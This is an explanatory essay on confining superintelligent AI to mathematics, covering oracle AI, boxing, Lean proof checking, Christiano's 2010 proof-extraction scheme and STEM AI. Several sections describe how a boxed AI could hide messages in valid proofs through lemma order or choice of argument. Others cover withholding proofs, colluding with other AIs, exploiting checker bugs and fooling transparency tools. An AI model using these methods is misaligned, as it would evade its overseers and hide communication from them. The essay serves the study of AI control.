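# Confining Superintelligent AI to Mathematics as a Safety Measure

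## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Confining an AI to mathematics is a proposed safety measure for superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than the best humans, possibly in only one field. People would build such a system but let it only prove theorems. Versions of the idea have circulated on web forums about AI risk since at least 2010, when no machine could prove anything that mathematicians much wanted to know. Machines can now prove such results. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) starts from OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, then measures 96 projects from the company's library of machine-written mathematics.

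A superintelligence could be enormously useful, but nobody knows how to verify what it would be trying to do. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they cannot look up a system's goals in its code. Good behaviour in testing is only weak evidence of good goals, because a system with bad goals would also behave well if it understood its situation well enough. The alignment problem is the task of giving an AI goals that people would endorse. Restricting a superintelligence to mathematics is a way to get some of the benefit before anyone has solved that problem.

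An older workaround is to build an oracle AI, which only answers questions and takes no other action in the world. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) describe the hope that an oracle might let people put off the alignment problem for a while and then help them design safe AI agents. They note that "oracle" can also mean, more modestly, a component that a larger system queries about one subject, and they count computer algebra programs, which solve equations and integrals, as primitive "math oracles".

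Confining an AI to mathematics usually goes along with boxing it, which means isolating it so that it can affect the world only through a controlled channel, such as a line of text from a computer with no network connection. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sketched a scheme that would use encryption to quarantine an AI and force all its output through a filter chosen by the owner.

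Even a perfect box must let answers out to be useful, and the oracle could use them to persuade the people who read them. Sarma and Hay quote a warning from Armstrong, Bostrom and Sandberg, who studied oracles in detail: "An advanced OAI [oracle AI] can literally offer us the world." The remedies Sarma and Hay list include allowing only yes or no answers, and resetting the system after each question so that it cannot influence its user over many conversations. Many of the answers people would most like to have are also hard to check. If the oracle designs a cancer drug, a trial can show that tumours shrink, but it cannot rule out every other effect, and a designer far cleverer than the testers could have chosen one they would not think to look for.

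Mathematics seems the safest subject to ask about because it appears to avoid both worries. A theorem about prime numbers does not mention people, computers or money, and a simple program can check a proof even if it was very hard to find. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) says that no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a mathematical falsehood, and that checking a proof takes little computation.

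In the comments under Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a reader estimated how much less computation it takes to check a proof than to find one. Checking a proof *n* bits long takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *n*. Finding one by blind search means going through up to 2ⁿ strings, which is already more than 10³⁰ for 100 bits. The estimate for checking assumes a simple formal system, and a modern checker sometimes has to do substantial computation along the way, but the gap is still vast. The proposal relies on this gap by having the machine find proofs and people check them.

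### Formal proof and Lean

Proofs in mathematics journals are unsuitable for this purpose because they are written in prose for experts and skip steps that the author expects an expert to fill in. A hostile author could hide a false step in one of those gaps, and referees already miss honest mistakes. A formal proof leaves no gaps, and its author writes it so precisely that a simple program, the proof checker, can check every step against a fixed set of axioms and rules. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a paper on verifying a piece of cryptographic software, dates the theoretical possibility of such proofs to the early twentieth century, though practical tools came much later.

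Lean is one such tool, a programming language and proof checker in which people have formalized much of modern mathematics. Here is a complete theorem in it, a little simpler than the one in Lean's own tutorial:

```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

The first line is the statement. The word `theorem` introduces it, and `both` is its name. The part `(p q : Prop)` introduces two propositions, which can be any claims. The assumptions are `hp`, a proof of *p*, and `hq`, a proof of *q*. The claim to be proved, `q ∧ p`, comes after the last lone colon and reads "*q* and *p*". The closing `:= by` marks the start of the commands.

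Those commands are tactics, and each one transforms the statement still to be proved, which Lean calls the goal. Before the second line runs, Lean displays the situation like this:

```lean
p q : Prop, hp : p, hq : q ⊢ q ∧ p
```

Everything to the left of the symbol `⊢` is available for use, and the goal is on the right. The second line, `apply And.intro`, uses the rule that proving each half of an "and" proves the whole. This splits the goal into two, first *q* and then *p*. The third line closes the first goal with `hq`, which is a proof of *q*, and the fourth closes the second with `hp`, a proof of *p*. No goals are left, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the last two lines were swapped, Lean would report an error, because a proof of *p* does not prove *q*.

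The tactics assemble a single expression, the proof term, which in this case is `And.intro hq hp`. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks that term and not the tactics, so it doesn't matter whether a student, a search program or a hostile AI wrote them. If they lead to an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. Research proofs in Lean can run to many thousands of lines, but they are checked in the same way.

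The kernel can also stay small as the mathematics grows. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) notes that a new proof may rely on hundreds of thousands of earlier results without adding a line to the program that checks it, because each of those results has its own checked proof.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that already works this way, using AI to help design verified hardware. No human reviews the proofs, and people check only whether the kernel accepted each proof and whether the statement proved is the one they meant.

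*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that Lean's kernel checks proofs and not statements. If someone had meant to write "*q* or *p*" in the little theorem above and typed the wrong symbol, Lean would still have accepted a correct proof of the wrong statement. Anyone who uses an untrusted prover therefore has to write the statement themselves, or at least read it with great care. The kernel is also software and can have bugs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, points out that someone could exploit a flaw in the kernel's logic to get a certified proof of `False`, from which anything follows.

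The kernel also accepts valid proofs whether they are padded or tidy. Aryal found that 40 percent of the OpenAI proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent in mathlib, Lean's main library. A theorem normally has many valid proofs, and the author chooses among them.

### Five claims

A proof oracle is an oracle AI placed behind a proof checker, so that its only permitted output is a formal proof or the checker's verdict on one. Most people find the idea immediately reassuring. The reassurance rests on several claims, which are worth separating because a reader may well accept some and reject others.

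1. *A checked proof needs no trust in its author.* If the kernel is sound and the statement is right, the theorem holds, whoever proved it and for whatever reason. The claim is about correctness. It does not cover anything else that an author might put into a proof which people then read.

2. *Pure mathematics has little effect on the world.* On this view, learning that a conjecture is true changes what mathematicians believe and not much else. The claim concerns what people do with theorems, so it could fail even if the AI were perfectly harmless.

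3. *Mathematical ability needs no model of the world or of people.* A world model is a system's internal representation of how the physical and social world works. The part of it that represents what people believe, want and approve of is the human model. The axioms of arithmetic mention neither, so perhaps a brilliant prover could do without both. A system that had never heard of human beings would be badly placed to manipulate one.

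4. *A prover need have no goals outside mathematics.* Agency means choosing actions for their expected effect on a goal. The worry about an AI agent is that nearly any goal gives it reasons to acquire instrumental goals, things worth pursuing because they help with something else, such as more computing power. The claim is that a theorem prover can be superb at its job and never want the computer next door.

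5. *The result would still be worth having.* A rock is safe too. Somebody has to pay for this system and prefer it to a less restricted one, and if the purpose is to reduce the danger from AI in general, its theorems have to help with that.

Not every design needs all five. Someone who trusts the checker completely, and lets out only a single yes or no, can worry less about what the machine knows or wants. Someone sure that the machine knows nothing about the physical world might let it write whole proofs for people to study. But the need for worthwhile results conflicts with nearly everything else on the list, since it is easier to believe that a theorem will change nothing if it is useless.

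### Output, knowledge and objective

"Confined to mathematics" can describe three different restrictions on a system, and discussions of the proposal often slide between them.

Confining the output means controlling what leaves the box. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, describes the strictest version, an oracle that releases only a single bit, the checker's verdict. Because this kind of restriction is external, it makes no assumption about the machine's mind, but it depends on the checker being reliable and the box being secure.

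A developer can instead limit what the system knows by choosing what it is trained on. STEM AI, for example, is a proposal to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) similarly argues that safety researchers should put more effort into systems that do not model people. The safety of this approach depends on the system's ignorance, which is hard to confirm from outside.

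The proposal also rests on the choice of training objective. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, developers can reward only proofs that the checker accepts, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof, its theorem prover for Lean. Such training never rewards an effect on the outside world. Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether a system trained this way would pursue only what it was rewarded for.

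A system can be under one of these restrictions without the others. If a general-purpose chatbot, trained on most of the internet, is connected only to a Lean checker, its output is purely mathematical, but it still knows a great deal about people and could in principle have any goal. A neural network trained only on axioms and proofs has confined knowledge, but its output is unconfined if it is given an open network connection. The models that solved famous problems in 2026 were general-purpose, so a checker could confine at most their output.

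Most proposals combine restrictions. *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is a fairly clear example. People would type in definitions, from the gradient of a function down to the axioms of set theory, but no proofs. The model would learn by generating random well-formed statements and trying to prove or disprove them. It would train and work only on formal mathematics, and it would output formal proofs. The author hopes to use it for research on the foundations of AI.

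### Who has argued for it, and who against

Hardly anyone has defended the whole proposal without reservation. In 2010 Christiano proposed a scheme for extracting proofs from an AI that wants to destroy humanity, but after readers objected he added a note to the post saying that the scheme does not work. The post also included an "extremely important disclaimer" that he did not think boxing was a good idea. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a later forum essay, considers a similar system, a boxed oracle that may output only provably correct answers to formally specified questions. Sarma and Hay recommend mathematical oracles as a research subject. Tegmark and Omohundro have a broader aim, which is to make proof the main tool for controlling advanced AI of every kind. Kumar and Garrabrant favour work on AI that does not model people, and name theorem proving as a suitable task, but they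 are unsure what good would come of it.

Yudkowsky, the best-known critic, mainly disputes the proposal's usefulness and grants that a sufficiently strict version might be safe. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a different objection. In remarks that introduce *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Soares says that really good theorem proving is very close to full general intelligence. If he is right, an AI with superhuman mathematical ability is unlikely to be limited to mathematics.

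## Restricting the output to checked proofs

If Soares is right that strong mathematical ability comes with many other abilities, the most dependable restriction is an external one on what the AI may output. A proof checker blocks every invalid proof, but most theorems have many valid proofs, and an AI can send a message through its choice among them.

### How a valid proof can carry a message

Here is the theorem `both` again, this time with two intermediate claims, or lemmas, which Lean introduces with the word `have`:

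```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := by
  have a : p := hp
  have b : q := hq
  exact And.intro b a
```

If two lemmas in a Lean proof, *a* and *b*, don't depend on each other, their `have` lines can appear in either order and Lean will accept the proof. If the author and a reader have agreed that *a* before *b* means yes and *b* before *a* means no, the order conveys one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question on any subject.

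Twenty independent lemmas can be arranged in 20! orders, which is 20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Since 2⁶¹ is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, the order alone can encode 61 bits, enough for any message of twelve letters. The author gives every possible message its own number below 20!, then divides the number of the chosen message by 19!. The quotient, from 0 to 19, determines which lemma goes first. Dividing the remainder by 18! determines the next lemma from the nineteen that are left, and so on. A reader who knows the standard order of the lemmas, such as alphabetical, can reverse the arithmetic to recover the message's number.

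A checked proof can hide a message in many ways. The names of the lemmas could spell out an English sentence, and including or omitting an unnecessary lemma can convey one more bit. A filter could rename the lemmas, sort them and delete the unnecessary ones, but it could do little to stop the AI from conveying information by choosing between two substantially different arguments. In general, if *M* different outputs would pass the filter, choosing one of them conveys up to log₂ *M* bits.

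Christiano worried that a valid proof could also encode a threat that would trick people into giving the AI more influence. Twelve letters leave little room for a threat, but a research proof with thousands of lines could hold a long one. The AI could also address its message to another AI that later trains on the proof, and people might then never notice it. Commenting on Christiano's post, a reader called jimrandomh described the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

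### Christiano's scheme for extracting a proof

Christiano's 2010 scheme is meant to extract a proof from a hostile AI without letting it choose which proof to give. He presents it as a story about a bottled genie that is smarter than all human scientists combined and determined to destroy civilisation. Its owner can either destroy it or release it into another world, from which it cannot reach ours. The genie cares more about being released than about destroying humanity, and the owner can create new genies at will. The genie represents an AI that simply wants someone to press its reward button before anyone presses its punishment button.

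Christiano's filter checks whatever the AI submits and reports to the owner only whether the AI succeeded. It withholds the proof because passing on every valid proof would leave the AI all the choices described above. The owner then rewards the AI for a "yes" and punishes it for a "no".

The AI could still send information by choosing when to succeed. If the owner could time the report to the millisecond, the AI could choose among 600,000 moments in ten minutes, which would convey about 19 more bits. To prevent this, the filter accepts submissions for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports at the end.

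The owner learns from a "yes" that the theorem is true, but also wants the proof. A computer stores a proof as a string of 0s and 1s, and the owner can recover that string by asking a series of questions, each put to a fresh AI. The first questions ask about the string's length, and the later ones ask about its digits in order. As an unrealistically short example, suppose the AIs can find only two proofs, 10110 and 11001.

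| Can you find a proof that ... | Report | What the owner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| is 1 bit long? 2 bits? 3? 4? (four AIs) | no, four times | It is longer than 4 bits |
| is 5 bits long? | yes | It is 5 bits long |
| is 5 bits long and begins with 0? | no | It begins with 1 |
| ... begins with 10? | yes | It begins with 10 |
| ... begins with 100? | no | It begins with 101 |
| ... begins with 1010? | no | It begins with 1011 |
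| ... is 10110? | yes | It is 10110 |

That makes five questions about length and five about content, so in general the method takes about two questions per bit. The owner gets the shortest proof the AIs could find, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short, and no AI selected it. The other proof, 11001, never came up, and no AI could have brought it up by answering honestly.

One reader, Oscar_Cunningham, asked whether a single question would be enough if the AI submitted a proof together with a second proof that no shorter one exists. The filter could check both and publish only the first. Christiano replied that the AI is supposed to be very clever but not omniscient. It might prove a famous conjecture but be unable to show that its proof was the shortest without going through every shorter string.

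The slow search is impractical for long proofs. A trillion-bit proof would take two trillion questions, which would take about 38 million years if asked one at a time at ten minutes each. Christiano's faster version needs about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours. It uses two binary searches, which find a number by repeatedly halving the range it could be in.

The first binary search finds the length. The owner asks for a proof of at most half a trillion bits. After a "yes", the owner tries a quarter of a trillion next, and after a "no", three quarters. A trillion is roughly 2⁴⁰, so about 40 questions settle the length.

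There may still be an enormous number of proofs of that length, so the owner narrows them down with random constraints. Each constraint is a test that half of all strings pass. For example, it might require an even number of 1s among some randomly chosen positions in the string. If the AIs can find *N* proofs of the right length, about *N*/2ᵏ of them will satisfy *k* constraints, so ten constraints reduce 1,024 proofs to about one. The owner does not know *N*, so they use the second binary search to find the largest number of constraints that an AI can satisfy at once. That number is between zero and a trillion, so the search takes about 40 more questions.

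Finally the owner asks for a proof that satisfies all of those constraints, and this time the filter publishes it in full. jimrandomh had objected that a few dozen yes-or-no answers hold far too little information to identify one proof among so many. In Christiano's version the last AI supplies the missing information but cannot choose it, because it can think of only one proof that will pass the filter. The owner gets a random proof instead of the alphabetically first one. There is a small chance of error, which Christiano thought careful design could make negligible.

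### Withholding a proof

An AI in this scheme cannot fake a "yes", because the filter reports one only when it has a valid proof of the required form. But an AI that has found a proof can withhold it, and the owner cannot tell the resulting "no" from an honest failure, so the owner has to punish every "no". In the example above, seven of the ten AIs were punished for answering "no", although all of them were honest. An AI asked for a one-bit proof of a deep theorem, for instance, could not have succeeded.

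The AIs could regain control over the result by withholding proofs. Suppose that 11001 and 10110 are both valid proofs, but only 11001 contains a harmful message. The AI asked for a proof beginning with 10 could submit 10110, but it stays silent. The owner concludes that the proof begins with 11, asks three more AIs, who all answer honestly, and ends up with 11001, the proof the AIs chose. Only one AI has to give up its release in this example. A real proof with a message in it would probably be longer than the shortest clean proof, so every AI that could supply a shorter proof would also have to stay silent.

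The AIs would also need to aim for the same proof. A reader called jsteinhardt pointed out that each AI could work out a natural target for itself, the alphabetically first proof that contains some pernicious message. The scheme therefore depends on whether any AI would give up its own release to help the others.

### Coordination without communication

Christiano at first thought that no AI would accept punishment. He reasoned that by the time an AI has to choose, nothing the other AIs do can make up for its punishment, so it should save itself. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that isolated AIs could still cooperate by recognising that their situations were similar and predicting one another.

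The idea comes from ordinary game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Now suppose each player knows that the other reasons in exactly the same way. They will then make the same choice, so they only need to compare mutual defection with mutual cooperation, which is better for both. *Acausal Trade*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, extends this to agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, perhaps without any direct evidence that the other exists.

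Christiano found this hard to accept for AIs with different goals. He asked how anyone could say that an AI that wants paperclips should sacrifice ten of them so that an AI that wants to save human lives can save ten. There is no common scale on which the gain outweighs the loss.

Christiano nevertheless added a note to the post conceding a gap in his argument, which he explained with Newcomb's problem. In it, a very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and a transparent box holding $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. But people who take only the closed box nearly always leave richer. Christiano thought that a rational AI would not take both boxes. He saw that his own argument, that nothing could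 help the AI by the time it chose, had the same form as the argument for taking both. An AI might even withhold a proof because it feared that it was in a simulation and that its real reward depended on the simulated version withholding the proof.

A second note, the one that withdrew the scheme, refers readers to remarks by two forum members, cousin_it and Wei Dai.

cousin_it's remark is about how much an isolated AI could work out. An AI that began by considering every possible world could estimate which of them were likely to contain an AI like itself. With a little intelligence, cousin_it suggested, it could probably tell from its own programming that humans are bipedal and that they run many AIs in boxes. It might then conspire with those AIs, or act at the very moment its owners were about to shut it off. Another reader replied that this might need infinite memory and time, and was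 a bad guide to what a real superintelligence could do. The reply is fair, but an AI in Christiano's scheme would need no such feats. A request for a proof that begins with 1011 makes it fairly obvious that somebody has already asked about 101.

Wei Dai's remark, from April 2012, supplies a reason for AIs with different goals to make a deal. It relies on a thought experiment that Wei Dai had published as *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. A powerful being looks up the millionth digit of pi and gives one of them control of the universe:

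| Millionth digit of pi | Who gets control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | The paperclip agent | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | The staple agent | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

Each agent gets the universe that is worse for its purposes. Before anyone computes the digit, both would gain by agreeing that whoever gets control will hand it to the other. For the paperclip agent, the deal replaces an even chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips with an even chance of 10²⁰. But if the digit turns out to be odd, the paperclip agent gets control, and honouring the deal means getting no paperclips. Wei Dai asked whether it should honour the deal even though it never had the chance to make it.

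The boxed AIs may be in a similar position. Before an AI starts looking for a proof, it does not know whether it will find one and earn its release, or face an impossible question and certain punishment. Wei Dai suggested that each AI might commit itself at that stage to cooperating with the others. An AI that then found a clean proof would withhold it. The plan would appeal to an AI beforehand if its expected share of what an escaped AI could provide outweighed the risk of losing its own release. The AIs would not need to communicate, since each could work out the plan alone.

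Christiano replied that he had learned a lot since writing the post and that the scheme did not work. He added that he had not defined the problem precisely enough for it to be "challenging rather than incoherent".

Nobody has shown that real AIs would reason like this. One participant in the discussion of the pi example changed position several times, then admitted to no longer knowing how to make such decisions. But Christiano had hoped for a scheme he could prove secure, which required a proof that the AIs would refuse to cooperate, and no accepted theory of rational choice could provide one.

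### What the AIs would have to want

Much of the argument in the comments was about whether the right goal could rule out such deals. Christiano suggested several goals that might. An AI could want its reward button pressed before its punishment button, or want to make its first paperclip as soon as possible, or care about nothing after a certain date. No later reward from an escaped AI would then make up for punishment now.

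jimrandomh supported this with some game theory. Suppose that an AI puts avoiding punishment above everything else, and cares about destroying the world only when its punishment is not at stake. It will then prefer a situation in which every AI answers honestly to one in which they all withhold. That is no prisoner's dilemma, because there is no gain from cooperation to begin with. But jimrandomh doubted that anyone could count on an AI having such a goal in practice. An AI that took over the universe might, for instance, find some unforeseen way to undo its own punishment, and would then prefer taking over to obeying.

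Another reader, nshepperd, imagined AIs that wanted paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons. Together they could arrange the release of an AI that would make some of each. Each AI would get less of what it wanted than if the released AI shared only its goal, but perhaps enough to be worth the punishment. Christiano agreed that this would break the scheme, which needed AIs that valued the owner's generosity now above world domination later.

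Vladimir Nesov asked why the elaborate questioning was necessary. If the owner can give the AI a reliable reason to be honest, he argued, the owner could just ask in plain English for the shortest proof. Christiano answered that you can only punish lies you can detect, and an owner who simply asks can't tell whether a shorter proof was available. With the filter, the AI can lie only by claiming failure, so the owner only needs to make failure unattractive.

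Yudkowsky replied that people who can give an AI a stable goal of their choosing are no longer discussing boxing. Christiano thought that a simple goal, such as getting a button pressed, would still be far easier to give an AI than the goal of doing what is good for humanity. A reader, DanArmak, was less sure, because an AI that improves itself must keep its goal through every change, and that might be the hardest part even if the goal is simple. Yudkowsky's objection is the more damaging one, because restricting the output was supposed to work whatever the AI's goal was.

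### Down to a single bit

Christiano's scheme fails when the owner builds a long proof out of many answers. A more cautious owner could accept one bit of output instead of a proof. In Yudkowsky's dialogue about the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, Alice and Bob arrive at this design as she keeps adding precautions and he keeps finding flaws in them.

| Alice's precaution | What it removes | Bob's objection |
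|---|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | Direct action in the world | It may come to want something other than answering questions |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and one radio link | Physical reach | The currents in its circuits affect the radio waves that leave the chamber |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing of its hardware | The knowledge it would need to control those waves | It can manipulate the person who reads its answers |
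| Nobody tells it about humans | Ready-made knowledge of its readers | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| It answers in a few bits | Room for persuasion | It can choose when to answer |
| The answer comes at a fixed time | Signals in the timing | A few bits of advice could still steer people towards a hostile AI |
| It submits proofs of theorems fixed in advance to a verifier, which emits 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it | Advice that people have to take on trust | None about safety |

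Alice wants to ask the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. The answer would be a single bit, but nobody could check it. Alice hopes that the AI cannot coordinate with future AIs, and Bob replies that it can, much as Yudkowsky had argued against Christiano. An AI that expected a favour from a later, hostile AI could recommend whichever policy made the hostile AI more likely to exist.

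Alice's last precaution is to have the AI produce proofs instead of advice. The proofs use Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of modern mathematics. People choose the theorem beforehand, so the AI cannot propose one that suits its purposes, and the verifier outputs 1 only if the proof follows from the axioms. The dialogue does not explain why thermite is used, but burning the verifier would presumably also destroy the proof inside it, along with any message that a curious mathematician might have found there. Bob concedes that the complete system "might actually work" but calls it useless.

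Even with this restriction, the AI can withhold a proof. A 1 is trustworthy whatever the AI wants, but a 0 means only that no valid proof arrived. If people submitted 100 conjectures that the AI could prove, it could choose which to prove and so send any 100-bit message. It might withhold proofs to make a promising field look hopeless. It could not get a false statement accepted as a theorem, and an owner who asks only a few questions limits it to a few bits. All of this assumes that the checker is correct.

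### Questions with one right answer

The AI could be allowed to output more than a single bit but less than a whole proof. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano suggested asking for unique answers that a program can verify, and jsteinhardt proposed the same remedy for the later scheme. For example, people could ask for the prime factors of a 600-digit number, in increasing order. Hundreds of digits would come out of the box, but only one string would pass the check, so the AI could only give the answer or withhold it.

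Computer algebra programs already answer many questions of roughly this kind, which lends some support to Sarma and Hay's description of them as primitive mathematical oracles. An early one, Schoonschip, did calculations in quantum field theory that contributed to the unified theory of the electromagnetic and weak forces. Sarma and Hay thought such programs were better subjects for safety research than systems that answer questions in ordinary language, such as IBM's Watson, because those systems' designs varied too much to analyze rigorously.

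Computer algebra programs usually give answers without proofs, and some of the answers are wrong. For example, the equation (*x* − 1)²/(*x* − 1) = 0 has no solution, because at *x* = 1 the left side is 0/0, which is undefined. A program that simplifies before it solves will cancel a factor, get *x* − 1 = 0 and report that *x* is 1. Sarma and Hay describe an error of this type and another in integration. The general formula for the integral of *x*ⁿ is *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1), but at *n* = −1 it divides by zero, and the right answer is the logarithm of *x*. A program that finds the general formula and then substitutes −1 gets this integral wrong.

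Mathematicians can usually live with such faults. Sarma and Hay were more concerned about a computer algebra program inside a larger AI, because the AI might exploit the faults to manipulate its user. They recommended connecting computer algebra to theorem provers, and gave an example of a proof that needs both. To prove that *n*⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number *n* from 5 upwards, the proof assistant Isabelle sets up an argument from each number to the next, and the algebra program Maple expands (*x* + 1)⁵. But if Isabelle accepts Maple's expansion without checking it, the proof is only as reliable as Maple.

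One remedy is to build the algebra program inside the proof assistant, which then proves every simplification correct. Sarma and Hay cite HOLCAS, a system by Cezary Kaliszyk and Freek Wiedijk, as an example. But existing algebra programs contain hundreds of years of human work, and someone would have to redo much of it. Sarma and Hay suggest an easier measure, which is to mark the steps that rely on computer algebra and give each a rough confidence level. That would help with accidental errors, but a hostile AI could search for the rare case in which a normally reliable step fails.

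## Restricting what the system knows

A filter has to work even if the AI knows a great deal about the people who read its output. A developer could instead try to build an AI that has never learned about people or the physical world, so that it would not know how to influence people even through an unrestricted channel.

Kumar and Garrabrant make the fullest case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models*, although they discuss advanced AI in general. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from how people judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan because it looks good after an hour's reading. They use "human model" to mean a model of how people judge. An AI that learns from human feedback acquires one almost automatically, because the feedback records what people approve of.

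### Why an ignorant author is easier to check

In their main example, an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. The developers first test it on invented cities, where it produces sensible-looking designs and supports them with arguments and measurements. These results are good evidence that the designs are sound if the AI has no model of human judgement. An AI with such a model may have learned to satisfy the people judging its designs wherever that is easier than designing a good network.

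Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are good, and that the planners approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs they approve 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 90 percent of the approved designs are good. Now suppose the AI understands the planners well enough to get 80 percent of its bad designs past them. They then approve 45 good designs and 40 bad ones, so only about 53 percent of the approved designs are good.

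Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit, and compare it to a student preparing for a test by studying old test papers instead of the subject. Even if the AI has no model of humans, developers who keep rejecting its designs and rebuilding it may end up selecting a version whose designs happen to fool them. But this selection happens only when they rebuild the system, whereas an AI with a human model can aim for their approval every time it looks for a design.

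The kernel checks whether a formal proof is correct, and an understanding of human psychology doesn't help a system get a bad proof past it. But people still decide whether a formal statement means what they intended, which results to pursue, and whether to believe an explanation that comes with a proof. Those judgements are more reliable if the prover has no information about people. Withholding that information does not protect the kernel, because a system that trains against a checker gets plenty of practice at predicting what the checker will accept. PrimalShadow, who asked on LessWrong about the dangers of a pure theorem prover, listed as the first possible answer an AI that finds bugs in the checker instead of proofs.

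The essay's other main concern is manipulation. An AI with a good model of human psychology could predict its overseers' mistakes and their reactions to different behaviour, which would help it hide its intentions or break into systems they believed secure. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," so a small error in building a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them.

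They have a similar worry about ordinary bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective in an AI that solves abstract puzzles, the AI will try to fail at puzzles. The same mistake in an AI that represents human preferences in detail could make it pursue whatever people least want. Even without a bug, a third party could threaten things people value to extort concessions from an AI that cares about those things. And a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

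### Traces of the people who set the problems

Kumar and Garrabrant thought human models would be hard to avoid. Developers often cannot write down exactly what they want, and an AI that understands people can fill in what they forgot to mention. Imitating some part of human thinking may also be the best way to do certain tasks, and this could give the AI information about human preferences. In mathematics, developers largely avoid the problem of describing what they want, because a formal statement specifies the task completely. But a mathematical AI may still pick up information about people through imitation, since the strongest provers so far have learned from a great deal of human writing.

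They also point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. For example, if the setter of a competition problem specifies that *n* is odd, an experienced contestant assumes that the solution will use this, because setters rarely add useless conditions. This knowledge of setters helps the contestant find the proof, and training on human problems could reward an AI for learning the same thing. Generating problems at random, as in the Alignment Forum proposal for a narrow logic AI, would avoid this, but most random statements are of no interest to anyone.

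A habit of using every assumption is a very crude model of humans, too crude for manipulating a mathematician. But it shows that a prover can benefit from learning about people even if its training rewards only proofs. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore treat human information as a matter of degree. They expect an AI that learns in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from text and video.

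### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turns this idea into a proposal called STEM AI, which confines a model's training to abstract technical problems. Developers would also use transparency tools, which examine a neural network's inner workings, to make sure that its computations involve only those problems.

Hubinger assesses the design's safety in two parts. The first is outer alignment, which is whether a model would be safe if it actually pursued its training objective. STEM AI probably would not be, because a model that was as good as possible at solving hard problems would probably acquire instrumental goals that conflict with human interests, such as getting more computers.

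Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. People usually hope it does, but with STEM AI they would be content with a model that falls short, provided it never considers the world outside the sandbox and so never competes with anyone for computers.

A model that thinks only about its sandbox could still build other models that think about the outside world. Suppose people ask a mathematical AI for a faster way to search for proofs, and it gives them a learning program. Even if the AI has thought only about mathematics, the program will learn from whatever it encounters when people run it, and inspecting the AI cannot show what that will be. The same thing could happen inside a single network that learns how to learn. Hubinger notes that every approach to inner alignment has trouble extending its guarantees to the models that a model produces,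 but considers the problem especially serious for STEM AI.

Hubinger sees two possible remedies and is unsure which is right. Developers could try to keep the model from containing any process that searches for the best means to an end. Or they could allow such processes but require them to be myopic, meaning they choose an output by some fixed standard and ignore its consequences. Either condition might be easier to enforce in a model that doesn't represent people, because a model that has to represent agents is more likely to become one.

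Both remedies depend on the transparency tools. Hubinger warned, while discussing a different design, that it could be very difficult to make tools that still work when a deceptive model is trying to trick them. A model that didn't know about the developers would have no reason to trick them, but the developers would be using the tools to find out whether it knew. So STEM AI is not obviously safe, and Hubinger also doubted that it could do anything for alignment.

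### Garrabrant and Shah

Garrabrant later decided that the essay had left out the best reason to avoid human models, which is that people could more easily oversee a system without them. In a conversation published in 2021, Garrabrant told Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, that with twenty years of effort people might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about humans. But Garrabrant saw no hope of telling whether an AI is modeling people to help them or to manipulate them.

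Shah agreed that the second distinction is harder to draw but was more optimistic about drawing it. Shah preferred methods in which people guide an AI's reasoning, for example by breaking hard questions into easier ones. Shah also argued that an AI's task largely determines how much it learns about people. A physics system would learn little about people even with human teachers, while a sales system would learn a lot however it was trained.

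Garrabrant persuaded Shah to qualify this. Grades can be fairly independent of human psychology when people grade only results, but grading the reasoning as well teaches the AI much more about how people think. Shah guessed, making up the figure on the spot, that this could increase the information about humans in a physics system tenfold.

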